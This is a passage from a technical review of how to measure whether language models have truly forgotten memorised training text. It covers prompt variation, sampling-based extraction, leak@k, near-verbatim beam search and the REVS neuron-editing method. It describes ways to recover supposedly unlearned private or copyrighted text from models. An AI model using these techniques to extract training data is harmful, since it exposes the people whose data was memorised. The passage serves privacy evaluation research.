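Some of the rise would appear even in a model that had never seen the passages, because the test compares the best of 1,000 prompts with a single prompt, and more attempts produce more lucky guesses. The lengthened prefixes also give away part of the answer. But luck can't explain the full recoveries. One passage was computer code containing a long hexadecimal number. After gradient ascent, the original prompt produced a garbled version of the number, but when the researchers changed a few characters near the start of the prompt,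 the model produced all 56 remaining digits correctly. In another passage, a notice from a California court, replacing the first few words with "stay" was enough to recover the rest.

Gradient ascent ran for only ten steps, and the original prompts still recovered more than a fifth of the passages completely afterwards. Jang and colleagues' rule would probably have required more training. The experiment shows that testing only the original prompt greatly underestimates what remains after light unlearning, but leaves open how much altered prompts would recover from a model that had met the 2022 thresholds.

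Neuron pruning looks much better in the table, partly because the pruned model often wrote repetitive nonsense. Given the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it added one line of its own and then repeated an aphorism about travel and books. With a longer prefix, it completed the real sonnet. With one word of the prompt changed, it gave the correct next line, then strayed from the text and described the poem as a parody. An exact-match score counts nonsense as forgetting, so a low score may reflect damage to the model. But repetition alone does not prove that pruning caused damage, because Xu and colleagues saw repetitive and incoherent text when unpruned models failed to recall a passage.

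### Is memorisation intertwined with language ability?

Huang, Yang and Potts deny that memorised text sits in specific weights because the model seems to store information about only some of the tokens and to fill in the rest as it would in any other text. If they are right, removing a passage without making the model worse will be very hard, and blocking particular prompts will miss most of the variants that also produce the passage. They add that better models will memorise more under current training methods.

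Several of their results fit this account. The control model's weights could supply much of the computation needed for recitation. In another experiment, a model whose attention layers had been trained only on ordinary text and then frozen still memorised about 40 tokens of each passage on average, about 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change. But "intertwined" is a matter of degree. The early layers with low values of $R$ suggest that some memorised information is stored in particular places, and the failure of three methods does not show that every method will fail. Russinovich and Salem's later method, described above, suppressed recitation with little loss on benchmarks. If suppressing the output is enough, the harm to the model's general ability may be smaller than Huang, Yang and Potts expected.

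The evidence also comes from small models. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only the Pythia family and, for most experiments, models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The two models in the swapping experiments had 160 million parameters each, and the unlearning tests used a single GPT-Neo model with 125 million.

Later experiments strengthen the case for varying a prefix's position. Xu and colleagues found that recall fell sharply when the prefix began even slightly after the first token of the training segment (the block of text the model processed at once). Longer prefixes helped at these later positions, but never enough to match recall from the beginning of the segment. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same large gap in models with one and three billion parameters. An outside tester usually does not know where the segments began,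 so a failed extraction from the middle of a chapter is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the chapter. Testing only shorter versions of one prefix may also miss the starting point that works.

Unlearning researchers now vary their prompts, but usually on a much smaller scale. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers a method for questions about images, describes a robustness check that uses one irrelevant piece of news text placed before each question and three paraphrases of the question. Huang, Yang and Potts used 1,000 prompts and took the score from whichever worked best.

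### Text that a model guesses

Prefix tests can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by counting text as memorised when the model worked it out. Huang, Yang and Potts came across this while asking whether Pythia 6.9B had memorised anything from a single exposure. About 94% of the memorised passages in their sample occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They read through the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four patterns:

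| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template, with the variable part usually in the prompt | 54% | Standard program code for reading and setting a variable |
| Variation on a common text | 21% | A psalm with slightly different spacing or numbering |
| Induction, where the text continues a sequence | 17% | Rows of rising numbers |
| Composition of frequent phrases by a rule in the prompt | 8% | A list of drug names with their abbreviations |

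The psalm is memorised text, but a search for exact copies undercounts it because some copies differ only in their spacing. A model could continue the number rows, however, without having seen them. As with the medical abbreviations described earlier, checkpoints saved before such a passage appeared in training could already produce it or a close variant.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this distinction into a classification in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They sorted passages that Pythia models continue correctly for 32 tokens into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six duplicates in the training data, reconstruction covers repeating or counting patterns, and recollection covers everything else. Recollection is the worrying group for privacy because it seems to consist of rare text memorised from a few exposures. It grew from about 4% of memorised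 passages in the smallest model to 11% in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubted that recollection is a separate phenomenon. They looked at attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. If two groups of passages involve different mechanisms, a classifier should be able to tell them apart from these weights. The researchers trained image-recognition networks to sort passages under 54 classification schemes and scored each scheme by its worst-recognised group. The scheme of Prashanth and colleagues scored 64.7%, and the networks often mistook recollected passages for the other kinds. The best scheme scored 89.0% with three groups: passages that the model does not reproduce, passages that it guesses because the prefix largely determines the suffix, and passages that it recalls. Sorting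 into fewer groups is easier, but this scheme kept its advantage after the researchers corrected for chance.

This supports Huang, Yang and Potts's view that memorisation from a few exposures is mostly an illusion, though less directly than it may seem. Dentan and colleagues identify guessed passages partly by the overlap in wording between prefix and suffix. Repeated wording produces diagonal lines in the attention weights, which an image-recognition network detects easily, so the good result for this group is partly due to how they defined it. They also used only Pythia models and did not check whether a model not trained on a passage would still produce it.

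Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a test that needs neither a second model nor the attention weights. A suffix $s$ counts as memorised with its prefix $p$ only if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

for chosen thresholds $m$ and $n$. To estimate $P(s)$, the tester gives the model many unrelated prefixes from the training data and averages the probability of the suffix after each. In the researchers' example, a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is likely after that prefix, but it is also a common placeholder elsewhere, so the ratio is low and the test does not count the phrase as memorised.

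In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual definition failed this test. So did about 40% of the sequences in the Training Data Extraction Challenge, the source of Jang and colleagues' passages. To check the measure, the researchers retrained a small GPT-2 model 50 times, each time without one target sequence. The test's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual effect of leaving the sequence out. This is reasonable support for the measure, though it comes from 50 short examples, each ending in a name. Text that fails the test may still be harmful, and the model may still have learned it from training, since a phrase can be likely after many prefixes because the model has seen it thousands of times.

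Some cases fall between guessing and recall. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a recent text, replacing tokens with random ones at different positions in each version. Even when half the tokens were random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. The model got the text from its training data, although no training example contained an intact copy.

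The distinction between guessed and recalled passages determines what a tester should count as a failure of unlearning. A model retrained without the passages would still produce those that the original model guessed, so a test set that mixes the two kinds can penalise an unlearning method for leaving ordinary language ability intact. Researchers who can afford to train a control model could separate the two kinds by running the same altered prompts on it.

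### What comes before the prefix

In Huang, Yang and Potts's tests, the prompt contained only a version of the passage's opening. Chatbot users usually supply other text as well, and many systems add documents from a search. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty and colleagues measured how such text changes prefix extraction. They tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), with seven or eight billion parameters, on 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile. For each passage, they calculated the probability of a 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix with the most closely related document from a collection of about 68,000, and the prefix with the least related one. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million.

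The totals understate how many passages changed status. With 32-token prefixes, Llama 3 8B had 116 extractable passages without added text and 95 with a related document. The overlap the researchers report implies that 28 passages stopped being extractable and seven became extractable. With 128-token prefixes, the total rose from 659 to 672, with 24 passages lost and 37 gained. Longer prefixes thus made the set of extractable passages more stable. In all three models, most passages that changed status had been close to the threshold.

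The probabilities of individual passages could change a great deal, however. Llama's probability for the next lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" rose from about six in ten billion to one in 7,000 when the prompt began with a discussion of words for people who love silence. Its probability for a piece of boilerplate from a business directory fell from about 6% on its own to below $10^{-21}$ after an unrelated question about plotting statistical data. A tester who tried only the prompt with the unrelated question would have concluded that the model did not know the boilerplate.

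None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the study is about the measurement method. A tester who compares a model before and after unlearning has to keep the surrounding text the same, or the effect of a change in context may be mistaken for forgetting. Including some passages well above the threshold also helps, because context rarely matters for them.

Chat formatting had a larger effect than any of the added documents. A chat system normally puts markers around the user's text and another before the model's reply. If the tester puts the prefix in the user's turn, these markers separate it from the suffix, which followed it directly in training. Satvaty and colleagues found that this substantially lowered measured memorisation for all three models and every prefix length. Nasr and colleagues argued in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023)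 that a chat model may still have memorised training text that it does not normally recite. Testers with access to the model's probabilities can avoid the problem by scoring the suffix as a direct continuation of the prefix, without the chat markers.

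## Sampling many times: probabilistic extraction and the leak@k study

A tester can recover text that greedy decoding misses by altering the prompt, or by keeping the prompt fixed and sampling from the model many times. Sampling is closer to how people use chatbots, since most deployed systems draw tokens at random and may answer the same question differently each time.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes and colleagues show that greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the next 36 positions and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and then diverged from the passage. Given the correct 37th token, however, the model ranked every remaining correct token first. Sampling would produce the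 whole 50-token suffix with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. In another example, the greedy continuation of a Wikipedia entry says a Japanese handball player competed in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics. Sampling reproduces the entry exactly 9% of the time.

Such near misses may be common. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) reports that about 90% of training sequences contain at least one suffix token that the model does not rank first, though many of these sequences may not be memorised.

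### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a single sample reproduces the text with probability $p$. It misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 samples is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. To reach 95%, the tester needs $\log 0.05 / \log 0.999$ samples, or about 3,000. For any small $p$, reaching 95% takes roughly $3/p$ samples.

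The formula also implies that if none of $n$ samples leaks the text, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 100 samples with no leak, the model may still leak the text in about 3% of attempts.

### Extraction rates under repeated sampling

Hayes and colleagues turned this formula into a measure of memorisation. A passage counts as extractable if $n$ samples from its prefix have at least a chance $q$ of including the exact suffix. (They write $p$ for this required chance and call the measure $(n,p)$-discoverable extraction.) The smallest sufficient $n$ is

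$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

The tester can calculate $p$ without generating any text, by multiplying the token probabilities described earlier after adjusting them for the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues used top-40 sampling, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each position and rescales the rest to sum to one. If any true token falls outside the 40, $p$ is zero. To check the calculation, they drew 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

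They then tested 10,000 e-mails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With no practical limit on $n$, the highest rates under sampling were 9.04% and 16.07%, but these include suffixes that would take an unrealistic number of samples to produce. When a suffix had to have at least a 90% chance of appearing in 500,000 samples, the rate for Pythia 2.8B was 4.4%, still more than three times the greedy rate.

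Greedy decoding can also overstate what users will see. If the tester requires a 50% chance of success, Pythia 2.8B's extraction rate reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples, and at 99.9% it takes more than 169. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but under sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every $n$. Ranking unlearning methods by greedy output could mislead in the same way.

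Given many attempts, a model might produce some suffixes by luck, so Hayes and colleagues also ran the test on 10,000 e-mails from outside the training data, taken from a collection for testing spam filters. At 500,000 samples and a required chance of 90%, the extraction rate was 0.3% for these e-mails and 4.4% for the Enron e-mails. The gap is more than tenfold, but the comparison is rough because the two collections are not closely matched.

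### Bounding a leak from a limited number of samples

A tester can calculate $p$ for an exact string, but an answer to a question can be worded in countless ways, so the tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, worked out how much a tester can guarantee from a limited sample.

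In the simplest case, each answer either leaks the information or does not. The tester counts the leaks among $n$ samples and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method, to set an upper limit on the true leak probability. If none of the answers leaks, the limit is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. The $3/n$ rule approximates this limit.

For graded scores, such as the share of words that an answer has in common with the true one, they bound the chance that the next answer scores above $x$:

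$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score $x$ or less. The bound is looser because it holds for every $x$ at once. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.038, so the limit is at least 3.8% even for a perfectly clean sample, compared with 0.3% under the simple bound.

Scholten and colleagues applied the simple bound to the version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but with sampling, the upper limit on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The measured leak rates could be lower. But if every question had the same number of samples, the model must have leaked at least once on each of those questions,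 because a question with no leaks would get the lowest possible limit, and most questions had limits of 10% or less. The experiment did not include a model that had never read the books, and such a model might have guessed some of the keywords.

To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied, and a weaker term that does the opposite for other questions. They also lowered the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, to zero whenever the model was confident on average, so that sampling became greedy decoding. When the first term was strong enough, the variation in answers to the forgotten questions fell almost to zero, but this helps only if the model settles on a wrong answer.

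### Leak@k: the worst of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leak@k*, published at ICML 2026, that average leakage is a misleading measure of the risk. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model leaked the answers to 19% of 400 questions under greedy decoding. Sampling barely changed the average, with 20.5% of responses leaking the answer. But the leak rate rose from zero to 10.7% on the questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding, and fell from 100% to 62.4% on those that had. Someone who could ask repeatedly would therefore get answers that greedy decoding had not revealed.

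Their measure scores the most revealing of $k$ answers. If $S_j$ is the grade of the $j$-th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

When every grade is 0 or 1, this is simply $1-(1-p)^k$ for each question, averaged over the questions.

The obvious estimate is to generate $k$ answers and take the highest grade. That is correct on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate $n = 200$ answers and average over every possible choice of $k$ of them. If $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is

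$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One leaking answer in 200 gives 0.005 at $k = 1$ and 0.64 at $k = 128$. For finer grades, the leak@k study applies the formula at every cut-off between 0 and 1 and averages the results. A single question's estimate can be far off when $k$ is close to $n$, but the average over TOFU's questions is stable. Across 25 repeats of the whole procedure for one model, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.007.

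The leak@k study ran the test on three benchmarks. For TOFU, it used a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and a separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct answer. For the news part of MUSE, it used Llama 2 7B and 100 questions about BBC articles, and graded the answers by their word overlap with short reference answers. For the biology questions in WMDP, it used Zephyr 7B, with both multiple-choice and free-form answers.

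The methods included GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO penalises the model for giving the forgotten answers too high a probability compared with the original model, and BLUR-NPO changes how training balances NPO's penalty against the retain set. NPO+ENT adds Scholten and colleagues' term, which encourages less varied answers. LoUK is the method by Cha and colleagues described earlier. The table gives leak@k on TOFU when sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. The last column is the average score on retained questions, where higher is better.

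| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
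| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |

Every method's score rises steeply as $k$ increases. LoUK appears to leak almost nothing at $k = 1$, but its score reaches 0.602 at $k = 128$. NPO+ENT does slightly worse than plain NPO at every $k$, though Reisizadeh and colleagues describe using only its training term, not its temperature rule.

How fast the scores rise with $k$ depends on the sampling settings, especially top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. At a top-p of 0.2, if the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, it is the only candidate, so the output is close to greedy decoding even at a high temperature. Leakage on TOFU barely rises with $k$ at this setting, but at a top-p of 1 it rises even at a low temperature.

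### What a model that never saw the answers scores

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. The retrained model has never seen the 20 authors, yet it scores 0.622 at $k = 128$. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score lower, so by the retraining standard, a high leak@128 doesn't show that either retains anything.

NPO and GradDiff do score above the retrained model, and repeated sampling widens the gap. From $k = 1$ to $k = 128$, NPO's excess over the retrained model grows from 0.037 to 0.123, and GradDiff's grows from 0.092 to 0.213. These differences are better evidence of residual knowledge than the raw scores, most of which the retrained model matches.

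A model can score well on facts it has never seen because some are easy to guess. One MUSE question asks which bus route number will replace 666 on the way to the Polish town of Hel, and the retrained model produced the answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. Grading errors may also raise the score, because taking the maximum over many answers magnifies small errors that an average would hide. If the grader wrongly passed one answer in a hundred, independently each time, about 72% of questions would have at least one false leak among 128 answers.

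Multiple-choice questions are even less suitable for repeated sampling, because a model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries. On WMDP, accuracy rose with $k$ for RMU, a method that scrambles hidden states, but this is weak evidence of leakage because guessing would also make accuracy rise. The free-form answers are more informative, and RMU also leaked more on these as $k$ grew when sampling was highly random. NPO scored zero on the free-form questions because its output was gibberish.

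Reisizadeh and colleagues count unlearning as successful when leak@1 is low and leakage grows slowly with $k$; they do not use the retrained model as their standard. They measure this growth by fitting the curve $1-L_k = (1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$, where $L_k$ is leak@k and a smaller $\gamma$ means slower growth. The retrained model has $\gamma = 0.155$, which is worse on this measure than BLUR-NPO's 0.135. Their standard suits someone who wants a dangerous or private answer never to appear, whatever its origin, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a model has forgotten its training data.

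### How one early token releases the rest

Reisizadeh and colleagues explain the leaks much as Hayes and colleagues explain greedy decoding's near misses. Unlearning makes the first token of an answer improbable, so greedy decoding never picks it. If sampling picks that token, the model assigns high probability to the rest of the answer.

The leak@k study drew 500 answers from an unlearned model to a question about the fee for a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the answers that contained the fee, the model gave "4" an average probability of about 0.18 after the pound sign, and the correct last digit about 0.86. Only two answers contained the fee, so these averages rest on little data. Prices also often end in ".50", so the high probability at the end may partly reflect that pattern rather than memory.

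The mechanism is plausible. The Pythia 12B passage is a clearer example of it, because a long run of tokens became top-ranked as soon as one token was right. The mechanism also fits Huang, Yang and Potts's finding that many memorised tokens depend on the words the model has just generated and not on the prompt. An unlearning method that blocks only the first step leaves the later ones in place.

### Training on the model's own leaks

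Most methods train against a fixed set of forbidden answers, so the model can still leak the same information in other words. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which searches for those other words and adds them to the forget set. After an initial round of unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question. On TOFU this means 20 for each forget question and five for each retain question.
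2. Grade the answers. Add leaking ones to the forget set and correct answers to retain questions to the retain set.
3. Run unlearning again on the enlarged sets.

On TOFU, three cycles took about two hours in total, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. With GradDiff as the underlying method, leak@1 fell to 0.001 and leak@128 to 0.041, and the score on retained questions rose to 0.397, above the original model's.

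The closest rival in the comparison is partial model collapse, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). It repeatedly trains the model on preferred answers from its own samples and never uses the true answers. On TOFU its leak@128 was 0.149, but its score on retained questions was only 0.235. Models trained this way often invent facts, write gibberish or refuse to answer.

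RULE's result on TOFU is less general than it looks because the method trains on the test questions and filters answers with the same grader used in the test. For MUSE, GPT-4o wrote new training questions from the articles, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with the test questions. Starting from a BLUR-NPO model, RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that much of RULE's success on TOFU depends on knowing the questions in advance.

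A score of 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622. The treated model fails to produce correct answers that a model with no information about the authors would sometimes produce by chance. Some of Jang and colleagues' models similarly fell far below their forgetting thresholds. In their ICML abstract, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE an initial step.

### Close copies that exact matching misses

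Leak@k can detect a reworded answer, but the extraction tests of Hayes and colleagues require an exact match, so a model can fail because of one comma. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B has a probability below 0.001 of reproducing the suffix exactly. Allowing small differences, such as the spacing around the dash in "money—that", raises the probability to at least 0.777.

That example comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They count a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) turn it into the true 50-token suffix. They aim to estimate the total probability of all such continuations.

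There are too many near-verbatim continuations to add up their probabilities directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the suffix by at most two substitutions. Sampling can estimate the total, but it is slow. If the total probability is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such continuation. Reliably estimating a total of 0.001 takes about 100,000.

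Their solution adapts beam search, which follows several continuations at once. At each position, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last position, it has up to 800 complete continuations, each with its exact probability. It adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. These are only some of the near-verbatim continuations, so the sum is a lower bound on the total probability of producing one. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

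The bound is useful because memorised text stays close to the top of the model's ranking. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, and at most nine tokens can differ from the model's first choice. For Llama 1 13B and one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact suffix had a probability of 0.143. The greedy continuation, which was also a close copy, had a probability of 0.148, and the lower bound on the total probability of all close copies was 0.716.

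The researchers compared four tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The sampling tests count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling probability | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text from after the model's training, so the looser match was not just counting lucky guesses. Close matching makes a bigger difference for larger models. For *Gatsby*, it added 76 extractable passages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one, of which 1,289 had no chance of an exact match.

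This matters for unlearning because a method can make an exact string very improbable by changing a single token. But Cooper and colleagues did not test unlearned models, and the search may work less well on them. The search can drop a memorised continuation if 20 others are more probable at some position. This can happen only when the continuation's own probability up to that point is below 1/21, or about 5%. In a model trained to refuse, various refusals might fill those 20 places. One version of the search discards any partial continuation that can no longer end within five edits of the suffix, which should remove refusals after the first few tokens. Even with this version, a lower bound of zero would not prove that the text is gone.

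### How many samples are realistic?

No single $k$ matches real use. Someone who regenerates a chatbot's reply a few times has a $k$ of perhaps five, while an attacker with a script can send thousands of requests. A company that runs a chatbot has to count everyone's requests together. If a million people each ask the same question once and $p$ is 0.001, about a thousand of them will see the leak.

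Hayes and colleagues choose not to recommend values for $n$ and the required chance of success, because a leaked phone number is worse than a leaked stock phrase. They suggest setting $n$ higher than the number of queries an attacker could make, a number the provider can limit. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use 100,000 samples as an illustration. With that many samples, Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if close copies count. By their comparison with unseen text, the model has memorised 68.5% of the book. The leak@k study stops at 128 samples, which gives a 95% chance of catching a leak that occurs in about 2.3% of samples, but a lower chance of catching rarer ones.

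The longer the text, the further a tester can raise $k$ before lucky guesses distort the result. OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen text about a quarter as often as training text with ten-token suffixes, but only about a twentieth as often with 50-token suffixes (0.04% against 0.74%). To keep false alarms rare under sampling, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had to require a probability of 0.95 for a ten-token suffix, but only about nine in a million for a 50-token one. A tester can therefore use a very large number of samples to search for a long passage, but a short answer that appears within even 128 samples is weak evidence of memorisation without a retrained model for comparison.

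Leak@k may also overstate how much a model gives away when the answers are short and an attacker can't check them. The grader is given the true answer and picks out the best match, but an attacker who sees 128 different fees for a driving test doesn't know which one is correct. This hardly matters for phone numbers or credit card numbers, which, as Hayes and colleagues point out, an attacker can check by other means.

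## Ranking the deleted tokens: remnant memorisation accuracy and REVS

Memorisation accuracy and extraction strength depend only on the model's first choice for each token, but sampling can recover a string even if none of its tokens is the first choice. Suppose a model gives each of a string's five true tokens a probability of 0.45, and gives a wrong token 0.5 each time. Memorisation accuracy is then zero, and the string counts as forgotten. Yet the chance of sampling all five tokens is $0.45^5$, or about 1.8%, which is roughly once in 54 attempts.

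In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed measures that account for true tokens the model ranks below first place. One averages the true tokens' probabilities, and the other uses their ranks.

### Averaging the probabilities

Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, kept the form of memorisation accuracy but replaced the yes-or-no count with the probability itself. Remnant memorisation accuracy is the mean probability of the true tokens, each given the true text before it:

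$$\mathrm{RMA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

In the example above, it is 0.45.

The score is the mean of the token probabilities, while the probability of the passage is their product. The probability of sampling every token after the first therefore cannot exceed $\mathrm{RMA}^{\,T-1}$, so even a score of 0.5 makes complete recitation of a 200-token passage practically impossible. The model could still recite a long stretch. Lee and colleagues used a forgetting threshold of 49.6% for GPT-Neo 2.7B. A 200-token passage could meet it even if the model gave 50 consecutive tokens a probability of 0.99 each, provided the other tokens averaged no more than about 0.33. Given the text before that stretch, the model would then reproduce all 50 tokens about 60% of the time.

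Lee and colleagues add remnant memorisation accuracy to Jang and colleagues' stopping rule. Training stops once extraction likelihood, memorisation accuracy and remnant memorisation accuracy are all below their averages on unseen text, which for GPT-Neo 1.3B were 7.9%, 54.2% and 48.1%. Jang and colleagues' threshold for memorisation accuracy on the same model was 33.27%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their comparison text, which they took from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. They expected this to cause only a slight variance, but it raised the threshold by 21 points, probably because the remaining text is easier to predict. Judged by memorisation accuracy, a passage on which the model gets 45% of tokens right would count as forgotten under Lee and colleagues' threshold but as memorised under Jang and colleagues'.

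To test whether remnant memorisation accuracy offers more protection than the other two scores, the researchers ran unlearning on three copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B and stopped each one at the threshold for a different score. They then gave each model the first half of a target passage and sampled 50 continuations at several settings. The model stopped by remnant memorisation accuracy produced the text with the least overlap with the original. In a printed example, the model stopped by extraction likelihood reproduced a software licence, the one stopped by memorisation accuracy reproduced the first dozen or so words, and the one stopped by remnant memorisation accuracy diverged after two words.

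This shows only that the new threshold is stricter, but Lee and colleagues conclude more from it. A stricter threshold requires more unlearning, and lowering the threshold for memorisation accuracy might have had the same effect.

Lee and colleagues also proposed a method, POP, based on the difference between the existing model's weights and those of a retrained one. If the passage was the $n$-th item in training, then in simplified form

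$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \theta_{\text{existing}} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_n) + S$$

The middle term undoes the training step on the passage, which is what gradient ascent attempts. $S$ corrects every later step, because those steps started from weights the passage had already changed. Nobody can compute $S$ for a finished model, so Lee and colleagues assume the passage came just before the last item in training. In practice, POP combines gradient ascent with a loss that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original predictions.

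The correction made little difference on GPT-Neo 2.7B, where both methods left the average dialogue score at 12.3. On OPT 2.7B, however, gradient ascent reduced the score from 13.7 to 1.2, while POP reduced it only to 13.3. Lee and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent did less harm to GPT-Neo because its training data contained many duplicates. If so, the mild side effects that Jang and colleagues saw in their larger models may be partly due to the choice of model.

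### How REVS lowers a token's rank

An e-mail address is only a few tokens long, so it would barely affect an average over a 200-token passage. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) introduces a method designed for such short secrets and a score based on rank. The method changes selected neurons directly, without gradient training.

It relies on a property of how these models produce a prediction. Each layer adds something to a token's hidden state, and after the last layer a fixed matrix $U$ converts the state into one raw score per vocabulary token. A neuron's outgoing weights form a list of numbers of the same length as the hidden state, so $U$ can convert them too. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary that indicates which tokens the neuron promotes. REVS finds neurons that promote the secret's tokens and edits them:

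1. **Choose the target tokens.** REVS targets only the two rarest tokens in the secret and uses a token's identification number as a rough guide to its rarity. The invented address "lewis.david@email.com" splits into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com". Leaving aside the domain, the two rarest are "wis" and "avid".
2. **Select layers.** Run the model on the text that precedes the secret, convert each feed-forward layer's output with $U$, and note the target's rank. The method edits the layers where the target ranks high.
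3. **Select neurons.** In each such layer, take the neurons that respond most strongly to the prompt (1,000 of them in Llama 3 8B). Among these, start with the one whose outgoing weights rank the target highest.
4. **Lower the target's score.** Convert the neuron's outgoing weights $\vec n$ into vocabulary scores, $\vec v = U\vec n$, and replace the target's score with a low value, initially −10.
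5. **Convert back.** Compute new weights $\vec n^{*} = U^{\dagger}\vec v$, where $U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that $U$ has. The conversion is inexact, so the program checks the target's new rank and adjusts the score until the rank is about right. For Llama 3 8B, this means about 105,000th out of 128,256.

The program then moves to the next neuron. It stops when the target's rank in the layer's output is low enough (around 750th) or when it has edited the maximum number of neurons (45 per layer for e-mails).

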